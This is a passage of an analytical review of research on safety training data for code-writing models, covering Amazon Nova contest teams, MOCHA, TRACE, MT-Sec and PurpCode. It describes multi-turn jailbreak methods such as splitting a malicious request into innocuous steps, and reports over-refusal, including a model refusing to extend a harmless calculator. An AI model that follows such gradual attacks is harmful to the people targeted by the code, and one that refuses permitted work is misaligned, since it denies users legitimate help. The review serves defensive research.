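| HumanEval | 78.0% | 94.0% | 87.8% | – | 73.8% |

The single-turn improvements are the best supported of these results. The malicious test has 830 prompts, so T1 complied with about 56 and T2 with 18, too large a difference to be due to chance. The vulnerability test has 1,000 prompts, and the drop from 144 vulnerable answers to 107 is probably real too. However, the malicious test favors models trained on this data. It has exactly ten prompts for each of the 83 attack techniques, and the basic refusal set has exactly 40 for each, so both were probably built from the same list.

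### Did more data make long conversations less safe?

In the same multi-turn conversations, T2 helped malicious users more often than T1 as measured by code blocks, but slightly less often as measured by the language-model judge. The printed rates all fit a test of 118 conversations. If that is its size, T1 wrote code in 54 of them and T2 in 74, while the judge counted 46 harmful replies from T1 and 42 from T2. T2 therefore wrote code in at least 32 conversations that the judge didn't consider harmful enough to count. Much of T2's secure-code data had trained it to answer suspicious requests with a safe program, which may be what it did in these conversations. The code-block measure is close to the contest's rule, so it shows how exposed T2 was in the contest. The judge's figures are better evidence of actual harm, and the difference of four conversations between the two models is negligible.

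The test may also have been biased against T2, because the team built it from Crescendo attacks and recombined tactics, and the Crescendo attacker had practised on T2. Suppose two models each fail in 30% of conversations, independently of each other. On a test made only from conversations in which the second model failed, the second would fail every time and the first about 30% of the time, even though neither is safer. The team's filter was less extreme, since it used a classifier for malicious intent to select conversations, but it would bias the results in the same direction.

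Selection of this kind could also explain why T2 did worse than T1 on earlier failures, many of which came from T2's own tournament. That set appears to include only 45 multi-turn conversations, so the rise from 46.6% to 57.8% amounts to five conversations and could easily be chance. The vulnerability rate rose much more on single messages built with the recombined tactics, from 6.4% for T1 to 55.9% for T2. T1 may have refused many of these requests or written no code, but the paper reports refusals on these tests only for CodeLlama, one of the outside models used for comparison.

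Selection can't explain everything, because T2 did slightly better than T1 on the Crescendo tests for vulnerable code, where selection should have put it at the greatest disadvantage. At most, these tests indicate that going from 30,000 to 84,000 examples brought no clear gain in multi-turn robustness. They don't establish that the extra data did harm.

The over-refusal result also needs care, because the scores are consistent with a test of only 59 conversations. T1 handled 42 of them properly, T2 handled 35, and the original model handled 58. The safety training clearly caused over-refusal, but the gap between T1 and T2 could be due to chance, so it is less clear that the larger dataset made over-refusal worse.

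### Did the model lose coding ability?

Coding scores did not consistently fall as the team added more safety data. On HumanEval, they fell from 94.0% for T1 to 87.8% for T2 and 73.8% for T3, which was below the original model's score. On Amazon's coding problems, they rose from 50.8% to 63.8% and then 65.0%. On MBPP, they were 69.9%, 69.1% and 67.4%, all above the original model's 64.8%.

T1's HumanEval score is surprisingly high. It exceeds the 92.1% that Zeng and colleagues measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a far more capable model, even though T1 improved on the original model by only 2.6 points on Amazon's problems and about 5 on MBPP. Some of the public coding examples may have closely resembled HumanEval's problems, and the paper reports no check for this. If they did, T1's score was inflated, and part of the later drop was not a loss of coding ability. The gains on Amazon's problems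 may also be inflated, because the training data included examples that Amazon had supplied for measuring utility.

T3's design could have lowered its score too. Before T3 answers, it searches the first part of another model's output for words such as "cannot" and "unable". An ordinary answer to a programming problem can contain those words, such as in a comment that a list cannot be empty, and T3 would then refuse the problem.

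### Two models in sequence

The team found that models good at refusing malicious requests often wrote more vulnerable code, and vice versa. So the team trained two versions of Amazon's model on the full dataset, one with the secure-code examples upsampled and the other with the refusals upsampled. The paper doesn't report how much it upsampled them or how each version performed separately, so readers can't tell how severe the trade-off was.

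In the finished system, the refusal model processes the request first and generates up to 100 tokens. If this output contains a word from a list of refusal terms, the user receives a fixed one-sentence refusal. Otherwise, the system discards the output and passes the original request to the secure-code model, which generates up to 800 tokens. The fixed refusal gives attackers no explanation to argue with, and the 100-token limit keeps the delay short.

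A filter like this can make a system look much safer without any improvement in the data. Let $f$ be the share of malicious requests that the first model stops, and $c$ the share of the remaining ones that the second model helps with. The system's malicious compliance rate is then

$$(1-f)\,c.$$

If the second model had been no better than T2, with $c$ at 62.7%, a filter that stopped 46% of the malicious conversations would have been enough to lower the rate to T3's 34%. The filter can also lower the vulnerability rate, since a refused request produces no code to scan. T3's better multi-turn scores could therefore come from the new data, the upsampling, the second model or any combination of these.

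The over-refusal result is more informative. Adding a filter can only add refusals, but T3 handled about 57 of the 59 harmless requests properly, compared with 35 for T2. The refusal model can have stopped no more than two of them, even though its training gave refusals extra weight. Something other than the filter must have reduced refusals. One likely cause is a set of harmless conversations that the team modelled on its multi-turn attack data, with the same number of turns but helpful answers throughout. This is probably the best evidence in the case that a change in the data mattered, but Zeng and colleagues don't specify whether the refusal model reads the entire conversation or only the latest message. If it reads only the latest, it would never receive the malicious messages that make this test difficult.

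T3's security gains may also be smaller than they appear, because the team used the same methods to make its tests and much of T3's new training data. The final dataset included corrected answers to earlier failures, and one of the tests consisted of earlier failures. The paper describes no step to keep the failures used in the test out of the training data. Carnegie Mellon's repair model had done far better on the team's own synthetic programs than on programs from the contest, and T3 could likewise have done better on the team's tests than it would on other code.

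### Results against the other teams

The tournaments provide a check that the team did not design. Amazon's leaderboards omit the teams' names, but Zeng and colleagues report that they came second in the first tournament and first in the second, so their results can be identified. Out of 1,000 conversations in each tournament, losses for malicious compliance fell from 92 to 53, while losses for vulnerable code barely changed, from 156 to 152. Utility rose from 91.9 to 100.

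The attackers had changed too, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the larger dataset. Still, nothing in these multi-turn conversations suggests that the team's second entry was worse at resisting malicious users. The perfect utility score also depended on what the tests included. The team's own test had found serious over-refusal after malicious messages, but Amazon's utility tests in that round evidently did not penalise it.

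The third tournament seems to have gone badly for Virginia Tech's team, HokieTokie. AI Center FEE CTU's *Team AlquistCoder advances to the finals of Amazon Nova AI Challenge* names the four defending teams that qualified, and Virginia Tech is not among them. Under Amazon's rules, a team could be eliminated after that tournament for missing minimum criteria, and Amazon describes the finalists as the top teams. If they were the four highest-ranked defenders in the third tournament, HokieTokie came last. The last-placed team lost 440 of its 1,000 conversations for vulnerable code and 66 for malicious compliance, and its defence success rate was 49.2%.

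That identification is an inference, since Amazon may have weighed other criteria. But T3 was the system the team entered, and its paper highlights the first two rankings without giving the third. A last place would be hard to reconcile with the team's own tests, in which T3's multi-turn vulnerability rates were less than half of T2's. If T3 did finish last, the most likely explanation is that it had learned to resist the attacks its developers could generate, while the other teams had switched to different ones.

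### Was it the data?

Zeng and colleagues' single-turn results don't support their conclusion that refining the data did more for security than adding a more complex training method such as DPO. Going from 30,000 to 84,000 SFT examples lowered the vulnerability rate by 3.7 percentage points, and DPO on roughly 9,000 preference pairs then lowered it by another 3.8. DPO also reduced single-turn malicious compliance from 2.2% to 0.8% and raised the over-refusal score from 59.3% to 76.3%. DPO was more effective per example, though it had the advantage of starting from a trained model and using pairs chosen for the two main failures.

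DPO did not help in longer conversations. The multi-turn compliance rates barely changed, and the vulnerability rate on Crescendo conversations rose from 28.4% to 37.0%. One reason may be that the rejected answers to malicious requests in the preference data were sanitised templates that did nothing, because Claude would not write malware for the team. Learning to avoid such templates may only partly teach a model to avoid working malicious code.

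The paper also presents its three stages as a controlled experiment in which the team added one bundle of data at a time and kept everything else fixed. But its description of the stages doesn't match its results table. In the text, the team credits the first bundle with reducing single-turn malicious compliance to 2.2% and the vulnerability rate to 10.7%. The table gives those figures for T2, which had also trained on the corrected failures, and lists 6.7% and 14.4% for the first bundle. The team then credits the corrected failures with reducing the rates to 1.4% and 6.7%, which are T3's results, and credits T3's multi-turn data only with the multi-turn gains.

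| Stage | Single-turn malicious compliance, text | Table | Single-turn vulnerability rate, text | Table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First synthetic data | 2.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% | 14.4% |
| Corrected failures added | 1.4% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 10.7% |
| Multi-turn data, upsampling and second model added | No separate figure | 1.4% | No separate figure | 6.7% |

The correction makes the early data look slightly less effective but doesn't change the broad pattern. Training on about 30,000 synthetic examples cut the original model's compliance with openly malicious single requests by more than 90% and its vulnerable answers by about half. The next 54,000 examples produced much smaller gains on the same tests. This is good evidence of diminishing returns for this kind of data, but the longer training run and the unknown change in the data's mix prevent a precise estimate.

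For multi-turn conversations, the case supports the weaker claim that a model trained on a large, mostly single-turn dataset can be nearly perfect on direct requests but still vulnerable to gradual ones. T3's results show that the team could reduce this gap on its own tests, but not which of its changes did so. Two more experiments would have largely shown which changes mattered. The team could have tested the new architecture without the new data by placing T2 behind the new filter, and the new data without the architecture by training a single model on all 117,000 examples without upsampling.

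## Does more safety data help over several turns?

More single-turn safety data gives little dependable protection against users who build up to a harmful request. Training on whole conversations has helped more in most tests. But conversations also add answers, tokens and new kinds of attack to the data, and no published experiment on code seems to vary only the share of conversations while holding the total amount of data fixed. HokieTokie's multi-turn compliance rose from 45.7% to 62.7% as its dataset grew, but the choice of measure and test conversations could explain the rise.

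### Why single-turn refusals may not carry over

A user can spread a malicious aim over messages that each look harmless. In an example from *MOCHA* (Wahed, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), the user asks for code that lists folders and then for code that deletes them, instead of asking outright for a program that wipes someone's files. A model trained to refuse openly malicious messages receives none in this conversation. *MultiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 10,389 multi-turn attacks and found that some topics that look safe in single-turn tests are much riskier over several turns.

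The model's own earlier replies may also make it less safe. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) attributes failures to a starting context that puts the model close to the border between helping and refusing, and to a feedback loop in which the model conditions on what it has already written. After four replies that contain code, the model is likely to open the fifth with code. In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply. A run of helpful replies could easily override such a limited effect.

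Training data also rarely shows a refusal late in a conversation. AlquistCoder's set of malicious requests consisted of single messages, and HokieTokie's 117,000 examples included only about 2,600 refusals from its escalating and recombined attacks. Because the refusals in such data are mostly first replies, a model trained on it may learn to help whenever a conversation is already under way.

Part of the gap needs none of these explanations, because a longer conversation gives the attacker more chances. If a model that has not yet failed has at least a probability $p$ of failing at each turn, the probability that it fails somewhere in $T$ turns is at least

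$$1-(1-p)^T.$$

If a model has a $p$ = 5% chance of failing at each turn, independently of the other turns, it has about a 23% chance of failing at least once in five turns. A model can therefore do much worse on a multi-turn test than on a single-turn test without being more likely to fail at any given turn.

Researchers have tested these explanations only in part. Rawal, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation*, checked whether longer input alone could be the cause, although they studied honest coding requests rather than refusals. They found that the relationship between the messages mattered, rather than their length. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote correct and secure code on 56.8% of tasks given in one message and on 58% when two unrelated requests came first. When the earlier messages built up to the task, the figure fell to 38.7%.

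Recognising a hidden aim may not be enough either. *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026) reports that models tended to keep answering even when they recognised harmful intentions. *When the Chain of Thought Knows Better* (2026) studied three small reasoning models in 15-turn conversations and describes cases in which the reasoning was safe but the reply was not. If this is common, examples that only teach a model to spot bad intent will not prevent all failures. The evidence on late refusals comes from studies that trained on conversations but also changed other things.

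### What 400 single-turn examples can do

In *TRACE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models without any conversations, using 400 harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a rejected one. They then ran seven multi-turn attacks and counted an attack as successful if any reply was harmful. The table gives the average success rate across the attacks after ordinary SFT and after the paper's own method, also called TRACE.

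| Model | Original | After SFT | After TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 62.3% | 58.7% | 26.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 60.3% | 27.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 56.4% | 53.7% | 27.3% |

SFT on single-turn refusals hardly helped. It made a fourth model, Qwen-3.6-27B, less safe, raising its average from 47.1% to at least 54.7%. The table omits a fifth model, Qwen-3.5-27B, because the paper's seven multi-turn results for its original version are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B, which looks like a copying error.

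TRACE used the same 400 examples but a different loss. It compares the model with a copy whose ability to refuse has been removed, and uses the difference to give more weight to the tokens that lead into a refusal. It also lowers the probability of selected tokens in the rejected answer and of their likely substitutes. So single-turn data can carry over to conversations, but how far it did depended on the training method. TRACE also increased over-refusal, with Llama-3.1-8B refusing 17.2% of the safe prompts in XSTest, up from 5.5%. A milder setting reduced that to 12.2%, with an attack success rate of 31.3%.

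Li and colleagues also show why a low training loss can't guarantee safety in conversations. Two models can behave identically on every training request, and so have the same loss, while one is safe at every later turn and the other at none. A guarantee needs an assumption about how similar the two situations are. Suppose training makes an unsafe next token $k$ times less likely after a single request. Suppose also that, for both the old and the new model, this probability differs by at most a factor $s$ between the request and a conversation with the same aim. Then

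$$Q_{\text{new}}(\text{conversation}) \le \frac{s^2}{k}\,Q_{\text{old}}(\text{conversation}),$$

where $Q$ is the probability of an unsafe next token. If training cuts the risk tenfold and $s$ is 2, the risk in the conversation falls by at least 60%. If $s$ is 4, the bound is 1.6 times the old risk and guarantees nothing. More single-turn examples may increase $k$, but attackers choose conversations precisely because they make $s$ large.

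The kind of answer may matter as well as the loss. In *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026), gradually escalating attacks drew harmful replies 52.5% of the time from the original reasoning models and 22.5% from versions trained on STAR-1, the set of 1,000 safety-reasoning examples.

### MOCHA: malicious coding requests in pieces

MOCHA, by Wahed and colleagues, is the most direct test of multi-turn safety data for code. They defined 13 categories of malware and had DeepSeek-R1 write 1,821 openly malicious requests. The same model then used known jailbreak strategies to write 5,430 disguised versions. It also wrote 3,601 conversations that split a malicious task into up to five steps, with each step disguised. The user's messages are fixed in advance, so they don't adapt to the assistant's replies as a real attacker's would.

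Wahed and colleagues used two tests of 200 items each. The first covers the categories in the training data, with 122 single-turn prompts and 78 conversations. The second covers logic bombs, programs that do damage once some condition is met, with 136 single-turn prompts and 64 conversations. They left logic bombs out of training to see whether refusals would extend to them.

The main measure is the rejection rate, so higher is better. Software first searches each conversation for stock refusals and for code, and GPT-4o judges the rest. Any code or useful guidance counts as a success for the attacker. It is unclear from the description how the software scores a conversation that contains code in the early replies but ends in a refusal. This matters because the attacker may already have most of the program by the last step.

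Before any fine-tuning, all 19 models in the comparison rejected conversations less often than single-turn prompts. The table shows five of them.

| Model | Openly malicious | Disguised, single-turn | Multi-turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.9% | 46.7% | 26.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 80.2% | 63.5% | 27.5% |
| GPT-4o | 84.6% | 29.9% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.9% | 57.5% | 14.1% |
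| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.9% | 12.0% | 1.4% |

Much of the decline happens before the second message. Disguising the request lowered GPT-4o's score by 55 points, and splitting it into steps lowered it by another 26. These models are all old now, so their scores are a poor guide to current ones, but the comparison is a reason not to attribute the whole gap to the number of turns.

Wahed and colleagues mixed 10,084 malicious items (6,721 single-turn and 3,363 multi-turn) with 10,000 ordinary coding tasks. The multi-turn items made up a third of the safety data and a sixth of the whole mixture. They trained with LoRA for one pass over the mixture. The coding score in the table is the average for first attempts on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with more tests.

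| Model | Rejection, known categories | Rejection, logic bombs | Coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B | 11.0% → 36.5% | 5.5% → 23.5% | 50.0 → 46.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 15.5% → 33.5% | 13.0% → 28.5% | 60.0 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 38.0% → 73.0% | 26.0% → 49.0% | 72.5 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 43.0% → 62.5% | 26.0% → 44.5% | 76.0 → 74.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 88.5% | 38.0% → 71.0% | 80.1 → 79.3 |
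| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 5.0% → 42.0% | 2.5% → 28.0% | 57.1 → 56.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 22.5% → 52.0% | 9.0% → 30.5% | 69.3 → 68.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 27.5% → 53.5% | 18.0% → 38.0% | 47.4 → 46.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.0% → 55.0% | 16.0% → 47.0% | 55.6 → 58.9 |

Every model improved on both tests, and the average rejection rate rose from about 22% to 48%. The models mostly kept their coding ability. Eight lost between 0.5 and 3.9 points, and Llama-3.1-8B gained 3.3. The gain on logic bombs shows some transfer to a new kind of malware, though the same model wrote those prompts with the same set of disguises.

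These averages hide large differences in multi-turn robustness. Wahed and colleagues give separate results for two models:

| Model | Single-turn, before | After | Multi-turn, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 50.8% | 72.9% | 4.9% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 68.2% | 90.3% | 14.1% | 62.7% |

Both models gained 22 points on single-turn prompts. On the 142 conversations, the smaller model went from 7 rejections to 26 and the larger one from 20 to 89. How much the same data helps over several turns can therefore depend heavily on the model. Larger models may be better at connecting messages, but size can't fully explain the results, because the 3-billion-parameter Qwen ended up ahead of the 7-billion one on both main tests.

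The fine-tuned models also rejected more malicious requests on four public benchmarks, by an average of 19.7 points. Three of these benchmarks are small, with 36 or fewer coding prompts each by the paper's count. The fourth, RMCBench, has 473, and the average gain there was 28.1 points. These benchmarks mainly test single requests. On ActorAttack, a multi-turn test about general harm, Qwen-7B's score rose from 46.5% to 55.0% and Qwen-14B's from 52.5% to 77.5%.

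Wahed and colleagues didn't train a model on the single-turn items alone, so their results don't show how much the 3,363 conversations contributed. They also measured usefulness on plain programming problems, which would not reveal whether a model had started to refuse harmless security work halfway through a conversation. In sample conversations, a fine-tuned model helps while the context is harmless and refuses once the context becomes explicitly malicious, but a few samples don't show how often it does this.

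At each turn, a filter joined all the user's messages so far and had a classifier judge them together. Without any fine-tuning, this raised Qwen-7B's rejection rate from 43.0% to 57.5% on known categories and from 26.0% to 42.0% on logic bombs, nearly as much as training did. Some of the gain must come from having a second judge, because most of the items were single-turn, where joining messages changes nothing. The gain is also consistent with scattered intent being a large part of the problem. Combining the filter with fine-tuning worked better than either alone.

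### Safety conversations from general chat

Outside coding, researchers have built several training sets of multi-turn attacks. One of them, SafeMTData from *LLMs know their vulnerabilities* (2024), has 1,680 safety conversations that pair attacks with refusals. The paper used it with ordinary SFT and with circuit breakers, a method that alters the model's internal representations instead of training it to imitate answers. Circuit breakers resisted multi-turn attacks better when trained on these conversations than when trained on single-turn data. They also beat SFT on the same conversations, another sign that the training method matters as well as the data.

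XGuard-Train is much larger, with 30,000 conversations in 13 risk categories. *X-Teaming* (2025), which introduced it, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 14,000 of them and compared the result with a model trained on SafeMTData and one trained only on general chat. The paper's own attack succeeded 22.6% of the time against the XGuard-Train model, 49.1% against the SafeMTData model and 80.5% against the general-chat model. By the averages the paper reports, a second attack succeeded more often against the XGuard-Train model (18.9%) than against the SafeMTData model (about 9%). *X-Teaming* suggests that training on SafeMTData had fitted the model too closely to the second attack.

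The same criticism applies to XGuard-Train, which did best against the attack method released alongside it. HokieTokie may have had the same problem, since it scored well on attacks its developers generated but did poorly in the third tournament. Each of these datasets also samples one attacker's behavior, so more data from that attacker may add less than a small amount from a different one.

The comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size, because XGuard-Train's subset had about eight times as many conversations as SafeMTData but they also came from a different attack. The two datasets are also usually mixed with general data in different proportions. *X-Boundary* (2025) followed SafeMTData's creators in using one part SafeMTData-based safety conversations to two parts ordinary instruction data. XGuard-Train is used with two parts safety data to one part general chat, according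 to *TRACE* (2026), an evaluation paper unrelated to the training method of the same name. *TRACE* also describes a set of 11,200 multi-turn preference pairs, released with the Red Queen attack, for which a far larger Llama model wrote the preferred answers.

Training on conversations seems to carry over to single requests better than the reverse. *MUSE* (2025) trained its defence on multi-turn data with no single-turn attacks, yet it lowered the success rate of one single-turn attack, which relies on switching languages, from 80.0% to 42.5% on Llama-3-8B. This is probably because the first message of a conversation is itself a single-turn request, while a single-turn example doesn't show the model how to handle later turns.

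### Separating turns from amount

In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) came closer to the comparison needed here, using models that read both images and text. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on either single-turn or multi-turn safety data and tested it on conversations averaging about six turns. The original model met their safety standard in 12.6% of conversations, compared with 21.8% after single-turn SFT and 41.6% after multi-turn SFT. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, lowering the single-turn model's score to 17.1% and raising the multi-turn model's to 55.5%.

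Hu and colleagues don't report that the two SFT sets had equal numbers of examples or tokens. Their 12,934 training conversations contain about 80,000 replies, so even with equal numbers of examples, the multi-turn model would have trained on roughly six times as many replies. Their safety grades also depend on how a refusal is phrased. A conversation passes only if its average grade is at least 2.8 out of 3. A bare refusal gets 0 and a refusal that lectures the user gets 2, so a model that curtly declined every harmful message would fail. Some of the advantage of multi-turn training could therefore come from better phrasing.

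*CompanionSafe* (2026) did hold the number of examples fixed, at 6,813 safe and 10,033 unsafe, but it trained a model to flag unsafe replies from AI companions, not to write replies. One version learned from labels on entire conversations and the other from labels on the first turn that broke the rules. The second version had a false-positive rate of 27%, compared with 46% for the first, and its accuracy was 3.3 points higher. This suggests that developers should mark the turn where a conversation first breaks the rules, so that the harmless messages before it don't become cues for refusal. MOCHA's conversations have such a label for every turn.

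A clean test for code-writing models could train one model on whole conversations and another on the same messages and answers cut into separate examples, which keeps the number of answers and their tokens equal. Some of the separate examples would teach strange lessons, such as refusing to combine two functions into one script, because the earlier messages that made the request malicious would be gone. The best argument for multi-turn data is that when the last message is harmless by itself, only the earlier messages can show whether the model should help or refuse, and single-turn data doesn't include them. The test would measure how much this matters in practice. Repeating it with 10%, 30% and 100% of the safety data left as conversations would give the first real curve of how safety changes with the multi-turn share.

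### The cost of training on conversations

In *TURNWISE*, Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026) measured how training on synthetic conversations, which were not designed for safety, affects a model's other abilities. They took single requests from an existing training set and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases or related questions to go before each one. GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B wrote the answers for the SFT data. They trained Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose original training data is mostly single-turn.

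The conversation score in the table is the percentage of cases in which a judge preferred the model's answer to a request at the end of a conversation over the model's answer to the same request alone. A score of 50% would mean that the earlier turns made no difference. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions.

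| Training | Conversation score | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no additions | 30.1% | 81.3 | 66.7 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 42.9% | 76.7 | 61.4 |
| + 20,000 conversations, mixed types | 42.7% | 75.6 | 62.7 |
| DPO, no conversations added | 35.0% | 82.6 | 68.0 |
| + 10,000 conversations | 41.2% | 81.5 | 68.3 |
| + 20,000 conversations, mixed types | 44.2% | 82.8 | 68.0 |

SFT on 10,000 conversations raised the conversation score by 12.8 points but lowered each of the other test scores by about five points. DPO on 10,000 conversations raised the conversation score by less but barely changed the other scores. Graf and colleagues suspect that SFT depends more than DPO on the quality of the models that wrote the training answers, because SFT teaches a model to copy those answers. They recommend using preference training or getting the answers from strong models.

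Part of the SFT loss could also be ordinary forgetting, which mixing in old data might have prevented. The SFT runs continued training a finished model on the new conversations, while the DPO runs added the conversations to the full original mixture, where they sometimes made up less than 5% of the data. MOCHA did mix ordinary coding tasks into its training data, and its models lost little. A developer who adds safety conversations by SFT should still check general abilities as well as coding scores.

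### When the user is honest

Multi-turn conversations also affect the other failure, in which an honest user gets insecure code. Rawal and colleagues built a benchmark called MT-Sec from 792 tasks in existing security benchmarks. For each task, GPT-4o wrote three conversations of three messages with the same goal as the original task. In "expansion", the user adds features step by step; in "editing", the user changes their mind; and in "refactoring", the user asks for the code to be reorganised. The original tests for correctness and security then run on the final program, so the results can be compared directly with those for a single request.

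Nearly all of the 32 models did worse over several turns. The table shows two of the best. The last column for each model shows the share of its working programs that were secure.

| Kind of request | GPT-5: secure | Insecure | Secure share | Claude Opus 4: secure | Insecure | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single message | 51.4% | 10.9% | 83% | 51.9% | 12.7% | 80% |
| Expansion | 34.9% | 11.9% | 75% | 30.8% | 14.7% | 68% |
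| Editing | 40.0% | 14.1% | 74% | 41.7% | 13.5% | 76% |
| Refactoring | 44.3% | 10.5% | 81% | 47.7% | 11.1% | 81% |

"Secure" and "insecure" here both refer to working programs, as a share of all tasks. The drop in "correct and secure" code is mainly a drop in code that works. In expansion tasks, GPT-5's share of working programs fell by 15.5 points, while its share of working but insecure programs rose by only one point. Security also declined, since a smaller share of the working programs was secure. The benchmark's method may contribute to the drop in working code, because it joins the code from all three replies in expansion tasks, and some programming languages reject a program that defines the same function twice.

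Models did worse when asked to write only the lines to change instead of whole programs. In the editing tasks on one part of the benchmark, o4-mini's share of correct and secure answers fell from 48.1% to 37.7%, and its share of working but insecure answers rose from 14.5% to 19.2%. Both shares moved in the same directions for all six models tested this way. This matters for training data because many coding tools work through such edits, while most published secure-code examples answer a single request with a complete program.

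Rawal and colleagues also tried reminding models of the relevant security weakness. On expansion tasks, a reminder in the last message raised the share of o4-mini's solutions that were both correct and secure from 30.6% to 35.5%, still far below the 49.4% it reached on single requests with no reminder. Repeating the reminder in every message helped less, partly because some models broke security checks they had already written correctly. This hints that training examples of secure conversations should show models leaving secure code alone as well as fixing insecure code.

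Long conversations can also cause over-refusal. No model refused any of the single-turn tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 2.7% of the multi-turn editing and expansion tasks and o3 refused 0.8%. In one case, Claude wrote a safe calculator and then declined to extend it to general scripts, a task it completed when asked in one message. Training on more refusals late in a conversation could make this worse unless the data also includes harmless conversations that merely sound risky, like HokieTokie's matched ones.

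MT-Sec tests models without varying their training, so it can't show that secure multi-turn examples would close the gap. AlquistCoder's training data included such examples, but the team didn't test a version trained without them.

When GPT-5 worked as an agent through the coding tool Aider, it wrote correct and secure code on 53.0% of single requests and 25.7% of expansion tasks, a larger fall than GPT-5 had alone. Rawal and colleagues saw agents lose track of which file they were editing and misuse their tools, and the errors compounded from turn to turn. The 2026 Nova teams worked on such agents, but none seems to have published findings about its training data by early December.

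## Does training on safety reasoning need less data?

Small reasoning models have learned to refuse most harmful requests from 1,000 examples with safety reasoning, and in one experiment from only ten examples. But ten refusals with almost no reasoning worked nearly as well, so the reasoning may not be why so few examples were enough. It is still unclear whether safety reasoning reduces the data needed to teach models to write secure code. PurpCode, the recipe behind the winning defence in the 2025 Nova contest, used about 32,000 reasoning examples and then reinforcement learning on many more prompts, and its developers didn't test a smaller set.

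### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to train models that write out their reasoning before they answer. OpenAI starts with a student model trained only to be helpful. For each request in a safety dataset, a teacher model is given the written rules for that type of request, works out which ones apply and uses them to answer. A scoring model that is also given the rules filters out poor attempts. OpenAI then deletes the rules from the remaining examples and fine-tunes the student on the request, the reasoning and the answer. The student has to learn to recall the rules because they aren't in its input. OpenAI then trains the student with reinforcement learning, using the same scoring model to provide the reward. The Carnegie Mellon team hid its policies from its model in the same way.

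A training example that contains only a refusal shows the model what to do about one request but leaves it to infer why. OpenAI argues that this makes older methods use data inefficiently and leads models to help or refuse when they shouldn't. A safety reasoning trace includes the reason. For the user who wants to record a flatmate's keystrokes, the reason could be that the recording is secret and the flatmate hasn't agreed. The same reasoning applies to a hidden camera or a location tracker, so one example might teach the model about requests that share few words with it.

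The loss shows where the extra teaching would come from. If $z$ is the trace and $a$ the final answer to a request $r$, then

$$-\log P_\theta(z, a \mid r) = -\log P_\theta(z \mid r) - \log P_\theta(a \mid r, z).$$

The loss on the reasoning trace trains the model to raise the right considerations, and the loss on the response trains it to act on them. Once a trace has concluded that a request is malicious, the refusal is easy to predict, so most of the training signal comes from the trace. But a model can also lower the trace loss by memorising stock phrases about safety. A dataset with fewer examples can also contain just as much text, since 1,000 traces of 400 tokens contain as many tokens as 16,000 refusals of 25.

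There is some evidence that safety training mostly needs to help models use what they have already learned. In *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, Wang, Qin and colleagues sampled several answers to unfamiliar jailbreak prompts from refusal-trained models and kept the best one. Safety improved significantly with more samples, which suggests that the models could already detect the harm, but not reliably.

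### How PurpCode used its data

Liu and colleagues collected 91,974 programs that might be insecure and kept the 7,288 in which an analyser confirmed a weakness, covering 90 CWE types. They used DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to turn these programs into 69,000 requests likely to produce code with similar weaknesses. Adding 24,000 malicious requests brought the total to 93,000 seed prompts. The team sampled from these to make 27,000 single-turn adversarial prompts and 6,500 multi-turn ones.

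The SFT stage, which the team calls rule learning, used a small part of this collection plus utility data. For each prompt, a model saw general safety guidelines, a checklist for analysing the request, and explanations of the weaknesses the prompt might elicit. The model wrote eight answers, and the team kept one that passed all the checks, if any did. CodeGuru scanned code for weaknesses, a language-model judge looked for help with malicious requests, and tests showed whether ordinary programs worked.

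By default, the teacher was the student model before training. Unlike OpenAI's student, PurpCode's kept a short list of allowed and disallowed content in its standing instructions, and lost only the longer guidance and the explanations of specific weaknesses. The instructions therefore still told it that insecure code was forbidden, but it had to recall details such as which function loads a configuration file safely.

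| Kind of prompt | SFT | Share | Reinforcement learning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure coding | 12,000 | 38% | 78,000 | 55% |
| Malicious requests | 8,000 | 25% | 8,000 | 6% |
| Ordinary coding | 8,000 | 25% | 46,000 | 32% |
| Security questions | 4,000 | 13% | 11,000 | 8% |
| Total | 32,000 | | 143,000 | |

Malicious requests fell from a quarter of the prompts in the SFT stage to about an eighteenth in the reinforcement learning stage. The reinforcement learning stage used only single-turn prompts and left out those from the SFT stage that the model already handled more than 70% of the time.

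PurpCode's reinforcement learning favours answers that score above the average of the group written for the same prompt. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{s},$$

where $R_i$ is its reward, and $\bar{R}$ and $s$ are the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. On secure-coding prompts, secure code earns 1, vulnerable code 0 and a refusal 0.8. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0.8 and 0. The average is 0.7, so training makes the refusal slightly more likely. If the model improves and the rewards become 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, the average is 0.95 and training discourages the refusal. The 0.8 therefore doesn't stop refusals from paying while the model still writes a lot of vulnerable code. The ordinary coding prompts probably helped here, because a refusal fails their tests and earns nothing.

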